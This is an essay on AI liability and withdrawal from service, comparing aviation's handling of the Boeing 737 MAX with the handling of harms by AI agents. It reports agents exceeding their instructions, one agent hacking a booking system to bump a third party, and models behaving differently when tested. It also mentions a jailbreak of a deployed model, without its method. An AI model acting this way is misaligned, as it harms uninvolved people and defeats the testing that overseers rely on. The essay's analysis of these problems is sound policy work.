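# Accountability when a highly capable AI causes harm: withdrawal from service, developer responsibility and insured accidents

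## The decisions that follow a serious AI harm

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking its own actions, such as running code, sending messages, spending money and changing records. Banks, retailers and airlines use agents for a growing share of their work, and some agents have done things nobody asked them to do. When an agent causes serious harm, someone has to decide whether to switch it off, who is responsible, and who pays the people harmed.

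The law offers only partial guidance. Courts have ruled on a few cases about what AI systems tell people. For example, Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability* that a German court in June 2026 held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. Agents that act raise harder problems. Few precedents settle who pays for the damage a rogue agent does, or how careful its maker has to be. Yet Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that leading figures around the US administration, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes mounting incidents and immature safety practices as agents quickly become more powerful and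 more common.

### The parties

Srinivasan (2026) sets out the short chain that most discussion of AI liability assumes, in which a developer builds the system, a deployer integrates it, a user directs it, and one or more of the three is liable. The developer is the company that trains an AI model and releases or runs it. The deployer is the organisation that uses a developer's model in its own product or operations, such as an airline that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. The user is whoever gives the system its task. One company often fills two of these roles.

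AI often harms someone outside the chain. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case in which a user asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer from the class. That customer is a third party, a person or organisation harmed without having bought or used the AI. Companies in the chain can agree by contract who bears which loss, but a third party has no such contract and must rely on the general law.

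Real supply chains have more links. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind it, writes in a summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, that it separates data providers, developers of general-purpose models, developers of applications, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. Srinivasan objects that even a longer chain assumes a single agent, while businesses already combine agents from several providers in one task.

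The regulator and the insurer are outside the chain. A regulator is a public body with the power to set rules, approve systems, demand information or order a system shut down. In October 2026 a new US task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that they must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy the harm. Eastland noted that the consequences of not doing so were still unspecified.

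An insurer collects a regular premium and pays for agreed kinds of loss. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) points out that insurance also lets small firms take on uncertain AI investments whose losses they could not absorb alone. Insurance can also change conduct, as when car insurers give discounts for safer driving. Kalinich (2025) made the same point about AI in *Guardrails and Growth*, testifying to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the insurance broker Aon that insurers impose performance standards on the companies they cover. Kalinich speaks for an industry that sells insurance, and whether insurers can do this for AI developers is disputed.

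### Responsibility, liability, accountability and compensation

People use these words almost interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion about AI harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes the first three in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*.

Responsibility is the broadest term. It can carry a moral expectation or just refer to the causal link between an actor and an outcome. The user who asked for a place in the full fitness class is partly responsible in the causal sense, since nothing would have happened without the request, but a court would not necessarily make that user pay.

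In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable, meaning legally required to pay for harm, after its chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about reduced fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the case on the duties of deployers.

Accountability includes having to explain what one did and to do better next time. It can fail even where nobody sues. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rated two incidents with its agents as critical but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. Until the disclosure, no outsider could ask the company to explain them.

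Compensation is the money that reaches the victim, from whatever source. If an agent corrupts a company's accounts and the company's own insurer covers the loss, the company has been compensated even though no court has blamed anyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expected existing policies, held by developers and by businesses that use AI, to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen up to then. *Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes insurance, which deals with who pays, from liability rules, which deal with who is responsible and why.

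Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the other side owed a duty of care, that it fell short of the required standard, and that this failure caused foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. An accident, as used here, is harm that nobody intended and that cannot be traced to a breach of the required care. Because this is a judgment about conduct, an event can be called an accident only after someone has investigated how it happened.

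### The decisions in order

One simple proposal for handling a serious AI harm, close to what aviation does with a faulty aircraft, runs as follows.

1. Withdraw the system from service, wholly or in part.
2. Find the cause.
3. Ask whether a person or company was at fault. If so, that party answers for the harm.
4. Ask whether the system had safety approval, meaning a finding by a government, or a body it authorises, that the system met a safety standard.
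5. If nobody was at fault, treat the harm as an accident and pay the victims from insurance.

Keeping these questions separate lets an operator shut a system down on suspicion, before anyone is proven at fault, and lets a victim receive money without first finding a culprit. Each decision also requires different evidence. A pattern of failures may justify a shutdown long before a court can use it to decide what the developer should have done.

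*Acting with AI* warns that the last step, insurance, invites moral hazard on its own, because people tend to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. The proposal addresses this in the third step, which leaves careless companies to face the consequences. But this works only if courts and investigators can recognise carelessness in a young industry. If they usually miss it, insurers will pay for careless harms as if they were accidents.

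Another difficulty with the fourth step is that the sequence gives no clear answer when a developer took every reasonable precaution but never sought approval. One government might treat the missing approval as a fault in itself, while another might pay the victims regardless. The reverse case, in which a developer held an approval but was careless, is just as difficult. Much then depends on whether the approval counts as proof of care, only as evidence of it, or not at all.

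Some proposals assign liability without establishing fault. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours strict, limited and exclusive developer liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The developer would pay without proof of carelessness, up to a ceiling, and no other company would have to contribute. This avoids a long dispute about who did what, but it also gives up the distinction between careful and careless developers that the five-step version relies on.

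### Why capable AI strains each step

A highly capable agent works without step-by-step instruction. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes commercial tools in which a single user instruction launches a team of sub-agents that act without the user confirming each action. People therefore have fewer chances to step in before the damage is done, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say of agents in general in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Withdrawal can come too late to help the first victims, and many others if the operator takes months to notice the harm.

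The same independence makes the cause of a harm harder to find. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, and any of them could have caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues add that when several agents work together, it may be hard to identify even when and how the failure occurred, let alone whose it was.

Copies of a flawed model can run in thousands of organisations at once, so they can do damage in more places than a careless employee in one office. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that, by 26 September 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models. This shows how far one developer's agents can reach, but the figure counts warnings, not losses, and the activity may not all have come from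 a single flaw.

When many clients use copies of the same model, withdrawing it takes it away from all of them, including the many it served well. Copies also complicate insurance, because insurers normally rely on losses occurring separately, so that premiums from many policyholders cover the claims of a few. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* summarises a white paper in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that flaws in widely used models could produce losses across industries and countries at the same time. The evidence for this is still thin. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that agents built on the same base model would fail together, but found little data from deployed systems.

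The difficulty of predicting what an AI will do is the deepest problem, because it affects both fault and approval. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour, anticipate its specific failures or demonstrate that such failures will not occur. But negligence requires foreseeable harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* therefore argues that users will often escape liability for what their agents choose to do, though it predicts that this will change as the dangers become widely known. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that this has already changed for deployers, because published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions mean that a deployer knows, or ought to know, that such harm can happen.

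The disagreement is partly about how specific a prediction has to be. Hardly anyone could have predicted that a particular agent would break into a fitness studio's booking system. But by 2026 it was easy to foresee that some agent, given a goal and internet access, would one day go further than its user intended. A court will tend to find an accident if it asks whether the particular act was foreseeable, but it may well find fault if it asks about the general kind of act.

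Safety approval is subject to the same uncertainty because it depends on tests. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous behaviour can go unnoticed until after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying model does as a chatbot, so testing only the chatbot would reveal rather little about the agent.

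### An example case

The following case is invented, and its numbers are chosen to make the decisions easy to compare.

A mid-sized developer sells an agent to organisations that use it in their daily operations. The agent exceeds its instructions at 500 of these clients before anyone stops it. Three people die, none of whom had bought or used the agent. Nobody at the developer or its clients intended harm. The developer knew of a precaution that would have made such an event less likely but had not taken it.

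| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Client organisations affected | 500 |
| Deaths | 3 |
| Total loss, including damages for the deaths | $4 billion |
| Chance of such an event in a year, without the precaution | 1% |
| Chance of such an event in a year, with the precaution | 0.4% |
| Cost of the precaution | $20 million a year |
| Most the developer can pay, insurance included | $1 billion |

The loss averages $8 million per client, which is modest for commercial insurance. Kalinich has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from an agent at one company, but not an upstream failure that causes a thousand losses at once (Tom's Hardware, *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*). The example involves half as many losses, all from one source.

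The developer can cover at most a quarter of the total. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of them does not fully deter it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that past a certain level of harm, such a company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get. For this developer that level is $1 billion, and the remaining $3 billion will fall on the clients, the victims and their families unless someone else pays.

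## How aviation handles a malfunction

Aviation has working rules for each of these decisions. A regulator approves every aircraft design, can ground every aircraft built to that design, and sets the conditions for flying them again. Investigators look for causes and leave it to the courts to decide who is to blame. Airlines pay the first part of a passenger's loss whether or not they were at fault, and carry insurance to cover this.

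Aviation's safety record is good. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, told Congress in May 2019 that the risk of a fatal commercial accident there had fallen by 94% since 1997 (FAA, 2019). That figure did not include two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. The MAX case went on to test almost every part of the procedure.

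### Approving the design

Before an airliner carries passengers, a regulator must find that its design meets published safety standards and issue a type certificate. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure condition is acceptable only if engineers expect it to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the MAX was the twelfth derivative of a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing therefore needed only an amended certificate rather than a new one, and received it in March 2017. An amended certificate lets the manufacturer concentrate on what has changed, and parts of an old design can stay under older rules.

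One of the changes was a larger engine. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, testified to the Senate that the engine and its housing tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly during normal flight.

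The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to make some findings of compliance on its behalf, because the manufacturer has far more engineers who know the design. Those employees work for a company that wants its aircraft approved on time. The Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation Committee concluded after 18 months that FAA oversight had been grossly insufficient and that the agency had come too far under Boeing's influence. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The staff took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate, since two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed in under five months.

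In addition to the problems with delegation, Boeing admitted in the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) that its employees had deceived the FAA group that decides how much extra training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft. The group based its decision on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training light, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions. In December 2020, Congress addressed both problems by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf.

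### A directive instead of a grounding

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA responded on 7 November with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to operators. As FlightGlobal reported, the directive required airlines to tell pilots about the procedure for recovering from an unwanted nose-down movement but did not mention MCAS. Boeing told airlines about the software in a separate message a few days later.

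In a risk assessment completed on 3 December, the FAA estimated that the flaw, if uncorrected, could cause up to 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet that would eventually number 4,800 aircraft. The estimate relied heavily on the assumption, reported in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds. The fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

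When the House committee published the estimate a year later, its chair, Peter DeFazio, said, "I don't know why this airplane wasn't grounded after the analysis was done" (Aerospace America, 2019). Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, replied that the agency had used the analysis to decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process.

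The FAA's estimate of fifteen crashes covers decades of flying and thousands of aircraft that had not yet been built. If each aircraft flies for 30 years and about 350 were in service that winter, the estimate implies a roughly 3.6% chance of a fatal crash somewhere in the world during the next year, and about a 1% chance during the three months that passed before the second crash. A regulator could decide that a 1% chance was low enough to wait for the repair, or that it was far too high for a known flaw that could kill a planeload of people.

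The estimate was also fragile because it rose in proportion to the assumed share of crews who would fail to react in time. If that share had been one in ten instead of one in a hundred, the same method would have predicted 150 crashes. One further crash cannot prove which share was right, but the FAA had little evidence for this number, the most important in its calculation. The House committee later listed assumptions about pilots' response times among the causes of the disaster.

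### The grounding and the return to service

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing evidence that the two flights had behaved similarly. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA had also run a new risk assessment the day before. At that point nobody had completed an investigation of either crash or established that anyone was at fault.

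The grounding in the United States lasted 20 months. The FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020, on conditions that applied to each aircraft and to the people flying it:

- Boeing's new software had to compare two sensors instead of relying on one. It could activate only once for each event, and pilots could always overpower it with the control column.
- A warning that the two sensors disagreed, which had not worked on most of the fleet, had to work.
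- Airlines had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers before putting an aircraft back into service.
- Pilots had to complete new training, including time in a simulator.

The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. Other regulators decided separately when to let the aircraft fly again. The European Union allowed it back in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it in January 2023.

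In a smaller case in January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded only the roughly 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, and within three weeks it approved an inspection that let them return to service. The grounding could be this fast and narrow in large part because the fault was easy to locate and inspect.

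### Investigating without blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty underlying international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating accidents. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, which expressly excludes apportioning blame or liability. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads. Other countries connected to the aircraft, including the one where it was designed, can send representatives, who may bring technical advisers from the manufacturer. Indonesia therefore led the investigation of the Lion Air crash, Ethiopia led that of the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the NTSB took part in both. The NTSB testified that its participation let the FAA and Boeing deal with safety problems promptly.

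The theory is that people tell investigators more if their answers will not lead to a lawsuit. US law supports this by barring the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages. Courts and NTSB regulations apply the bar to the board's conclusions, including its finding of probable cause, but not to the factual reports its investigators compile. A victim's lawyer can therefore show a jury what the flight recorder contained, but must find an independent expert to explain what caused the crash.

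Investigators can still disagree about the cause of a crash when the investigation doesn't assign blame. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, focused on MCAS and on an electrical fault that the investigators thought had disabled the sensor. The NTSB publicly objected that the report neglected the crew's performance, and said that a bird had probably struck the sensor. Each side preferred an explanation that was more favorable to its own country's companies.

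Investigations start after something has gone wrong, so to learn about problems earlier, the FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and hazards, and NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports. NASA makes a good intermediary because it has no power to punish anyone. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. Someone who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way.

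The reporting system produces a great deal of information, but someone still has to act on it. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, a US airline captain used the system to complain that the plane's flight manual was badly inadequate. The report attracted public attention only after the second crash.

### What the airline pays

Airlines compensate passengers without waiting for the investigation to finish. The Montreal Convention of 1999, which governs international flights between most countries, sets two tiers of airline liability for a passenger's death or bodily injury.

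In the lower tier, the family has to prove its loss but not that the airline was at fault, and the airline is liable even if it proves that it was careful. Since 28 December 2024, this tier has covered losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights per passenger, or roughly $200,000. (The special drawing right is a unit that the International Monetary Fund calculates from several currencies.) Above that amount, the airline still owes the whole of the proven loss unless it can show that it was not negligent or that somebody else's negligence was the only cause. The airline therefore bears the burden of proof on negligence, which normally falls on the victim. Compensation in either tier can be reduced if the passenger's own negligence contributed to the harm. An airline that has paid can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

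The convention also requires member states to make their airlines carry adequate insurance. The European Union, for instance, sets the minimum at 250,000 special drawing rights per passenger.

Airlines pay under these rules only if there has been an "accident". The US Supreme Court defined the word in *Air France v. Saks* (1985), under the predecessor to the Montreal Convention. Valerie Saks had gone deaf in one ear as her flight descended, although the cabin pressure system was working normally. The Court ruled that an accident is "an unexpected or unusual event or happening that is external to the passenger", so the airline did not have to pay. Courts still disagree about borderline cases. Law360's *Justices Skip American Airlines Teen In-Flight Death Suit* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear a case seeking to clarify the definition, brought by the family of a 14-year-old who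 died of cardiac arrest on board.

This definition does not depend on fault. A crash that results from gross carelessness is still an accident under the convention, and the lower tier pays for it. But in the five-step proposal for AI, someone has to determine fault before the insurance pays. Families get money sooner in aviation because fault is left until later.

The convention does not apply to purely domestic journeys, and the Lion Air flight was domestic. It also covers only passengers, so people on the ground depend on national law. In the United Kingdom the owner of an aircraft is strictly liable for damage on the ground, while in much of the United States victims have to prove negligence. The closest equivalent in aviation to the three people who die in the example case is someone whose house is hit by an aircraft, and the international rules are weakest for those victims.

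### What the manufacturer pays

The lower tier is also small. At today's limit, it would total about $30 million for all 149 passengers on the Ethiopian flight. In August 2026, a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to one victim's family, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). Another Chicago jury had awarded a second family $49.5 million in May, and the first jury to decide one of these lawsuits against Boeing had awarded a third family about $28 million in November 2025.

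The juries in these trials decided only how much Boeing owed, because Boeing had accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021. In return, the families gave up claims for punitive damages. Boeing settled the vast majority of the other claims on undisclosed terms, CP24 reports, and by August 2026 few remained. The families have mostly received compensation, but no civil jury has publicly examined how Boeing designed MCAS. The lawyer for Naoise Connolly Ryan, the widow in the August case, said that Ryan wanted accountability from a jury and did not want to accept money directly from Boeing.

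The FAA's approval did not protect Boeing from these suits. The leading case is *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016). David Sikkelee had died in the crash of a small Cessna, and his widow blamed a defect in the engine's carburettor. A federal appeals court rejected the defendants' argument that federal approval of the engine ruled out claims under state law. It treated the type certificate as a minimum, and held that state product liability law still applies unless a manufacturer cannot obey both the state's requirements and the federal ones. In 2018 the same court also rejected the engine maker's argument that it could not have changed the design without the FAA's permission, because nothing showed that the FAA would have refused.

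Congress has limited manufacturers' liability in a narrower way. By the 1980s the makers of small aircraft faced lawsuits over machines that had been flying for decades, and in 1986 Cessna stopped building piston-engined aircraft. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most claims against the manufacturer once an aircraft or part is more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed building piston aircraft soon after the act passed. The act covers only aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that were not flying a scheduled service, so it does not protect Boeing from claims over the MAX.

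Two of the act's exceptions bear on AI. A manufacturer loses the protection if it knowingly misled the FAA about a relevant safety matter, and people who were not aboard the aircraft can still sue. Congress evidently thought a manufacturer should not benefit from an approval it got by deception, and that a time limit was harder to justify against people who had not chosen to fly.

Insurance pays some of a manufacturer's costs, though sometimes only after a dispute. Law360's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row* describes an arbitration over Boeing's coverage for the Ethiopian crash in which the two sides could not agree on an umpire.

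### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. As the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts, prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. They did not charge the company with causing the deaths or designing a dangerous aircraft. Only one employee stood trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

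Along with the charge, prosecutors filed an agreement to drop it after three years if Boeing paid just over $2.5 billion and improved its compliance with fraud laws (NewsNation, *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*). In early January 2024, two days before the three years were up, the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft. The Justice Department's official account of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, records that the department declared Boeing in breach that May for failing to build an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024, but the judge rejected the plea deal in December. In May 2025 the two sides signed another agreement, in which the department agreed not to prosecute.

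| Payment | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement, new money |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | none |
| Compliance, quality and safety programmes | no fixed sum | $455 million |
| Total | $2.51 billion | $1.14 billion |

Most of the money in 2021 went to Boeing's own customers, and the penalty was less than a tenth of the total (Michigan Public, 2021). Divided equally, the two family funds come to about $2.7 million for each person killed. Families who take this money can still sue. Boeing is not allowed to recover the new penalty from anyone else, including an insurer. The Justice Department described the combined penalty of $487.2 million as the most the law allowed, although some families disputed the calculation. If the department is right, a tougher prosecutor could not have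 obtained a larger fine on this charge.

A judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that the deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. Families who wanted a trial appealed and lost. In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had ruled that it was too early for them to challenge the 2021 agreement, according to their lawyer's post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In March 2026 the court ruled that they were too late, because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement, and that it had no power to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. It refused a rehearing in May 2026, and its decision took effect in June.

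Boeing paid large sums and admitted deceiving its regulator, but no court convicted it, and more than seven years passed between the second crash and the end of the families' appeal. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone designing an approval system for AI, because approval depends on accurate information, and the penalty for deceiving the regulator was slow and uncertain.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

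Aviation's sequence applies well to AI, because nothing about AI prevents a government from keeping withdrawal, investigation and a first payment separate from the question of fault. Delegated certification would also create the same conflict of interest, which may well be worse with AI, since developers have an even greater knowledge advantage over governments than Boeing had.

Aviation's approval process is much harder to copy for AI. The FAA could test the MAX against published standards that engineers had refined over decades, and it still missed the flaw. There is no agreed equivalent for AI agents of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or agreed way to measure it. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested, a problem that aircraft don't pose.

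Faults in AI are harder to reproduce as well. MCAS would push the nose down every time it received the same false sensor reading, so engineers could recreate the failure in a simulator and check that the new software prevented it. An agent's choices usually involve some randomness, and they depend on websites, messages and other systems that may have changed by the time anyone investigates. A developer with complete logs can replay part of what happened but may still not learn why the agent did it. Boeing could also change one function and leave the rest of the aircraft alone, whereas retraining a model to remove one behaviour can alter others. Testing only for the original fault would therefore not be enough to justify returning the model to service.

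Stopping an AI model is easier than grounding a fleet of aircraft if the developer runs the model only on its own servers, because the company can cut off every customer at once. It is harder if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy and run it. Every airliner has a registration number and has to land at an airport, where an inspector can find it. Downloaded copies of a model have no registration number and don't have to pass through any place where they can be inspected, so ordering the developer to withdraw the model won't remove them.

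The people who control an airliner are licensed pilots who train on that type of aircraft and follow a manual. Even so, the FAA's assumption about how they would react was the weakest part of its estimate. An AI agent takes instructions from people with no training, who can give it new goals, connect it to new tools and sometimes persuade it to ignore its safeguards. They partly determine its behaviour, which makes it harder both to approve the system in advance and to blame the developer afterwards.

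The last difference is the size of the worst loss. A crash usually harms the people on one aircraft and perhaps some below it, and Boeing could pay $2.5 billion and stay in business. The developer in the example case can pay only a quarter of the loss. Only once, on 11 September 2001, has a loss been too large for aviation's own scheme. Within days, insurers gave notice that they would limit airlines' cover for third-party damage from war and terrorism to $50 million. The US government had to insure the airlines, and Congress capped their liability for the attacks and set up a public fund to pay the victims.

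## Taking the system out of service and letting it return

The FAA's strongest measure against the 737 MAX was a grounding order that covered every aircraft of the type. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can act more narrowly, by cutting off one customer or removing one tool within minutes. It is less clear who may order a withdrawal, on what evidence, and what the developer must do to return the model to service.

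### From restricted access to deletion

O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out the choices in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which borrowed from the way companies respond to cyberattacks. Their scheme covers only models that the developer still controls. From mild to severe, the measures are roughly these:

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs dependent users |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Harm by known abusers, or by anyone outside an approved list | Nothing for those who keep access, everything for those who lose it |
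| Limiting rates | Harm that depends on volume, such as mass fraud | Slower work, especially at busy times |
| Removing features | Harm that needs a particular tool, such as making payments | The tasks that need the tool |
| Barring uses | Harm in one field, if users obey or the developer can detect violations | The model's help in that field |
| Full shutdown | All further harm from copies the developer runs | Every task, until they find a substitute |
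| Deleting the model | Any later restart or theft of the deleted copies | The model, permanently |

The right measure depends on how the harm happens. A rate limit hardly helps against an agent that can do $8 million of damage in a single task. Removing features is often a good choice for agents, because most of the damage comes from what they can change. A hospital's agent that can read the appointment book but not edit it can still answer patients' questions while staff make the changes. But the developer has to know which feature caused the damage, and it may not know on the first day. In that case, it makes sense to start with a severe measure and loosen it as the developer learns more.

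A shutdown can also cause harm. If a developer stops an agent halfway through a payroll run, half the staff may go unpaid. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers prepare for withdrawal and get their customers' agreement that they may withdraw a model. Customers need a way to work without the model, and the developer needs a way to finish or undo tasks in progress.

Withdrawal can also destroy evidence. If a developer overwrites a faulty model with a corrected version and keeps no copy, nobody can run the old one to find out what happened. The developer should keep the exact weights, the safety filters and settings in use at the time, and the logs of what the agent did. Logs often expire. Anthropic, for example, introduced 30-day storage of customer data for its Fable 5 model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).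 Thirty days would be too short for incidents like the two critical ones at OpenAI, which the company discovered only months later. So the first order after a serious harm should suspend all routine deletion.

Keeping a dangerous model is also risky, because someone could steal it. Storing a sealed copy on a machine with no internet connection reduces that risk. Deletion can wait until investigators and courts have finished.

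### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two, released on 9 June, share the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

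The government knew about the release beforehand. Anthropic wrote that US officials had worked with it in the weeks before to test Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company saying that the government had received several notices of the launch and had not objected.

Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told the administration. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".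 Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered customers abroad, foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

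The Commerce Department may have used a rule about foreigners to get a worldwide shutdown. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### What the two sides dispute

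Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable to do something its safeguards should have blocked. They disagree about how dangerous that was and whether Anthropic refused to act.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He said that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the administration had then "reluctantly" imposed the controls, Tom's Hardware reported. Sacks described the flaw as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

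On the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. The statement does not mention a refusal. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that Fable had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and that every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

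Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Axios reports that outside cybersecurity experts also told the administration, in an open letter, that other leading models had the same problem. But the US official told Axios that the National Security Agency had judged Anthropic's first repairs inadequate, as had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. These accounts are compatible, since a strong safeguard can still have a gap that an agency wants closed.

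The public evidence on the severity of the flaw favours Anthropic, partly because the government has published none. Only the people on the calls know whether Amodei refused a reasonable request.

In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Kessler said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

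### The terms of return

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to listed organisations, which included over 100 US companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

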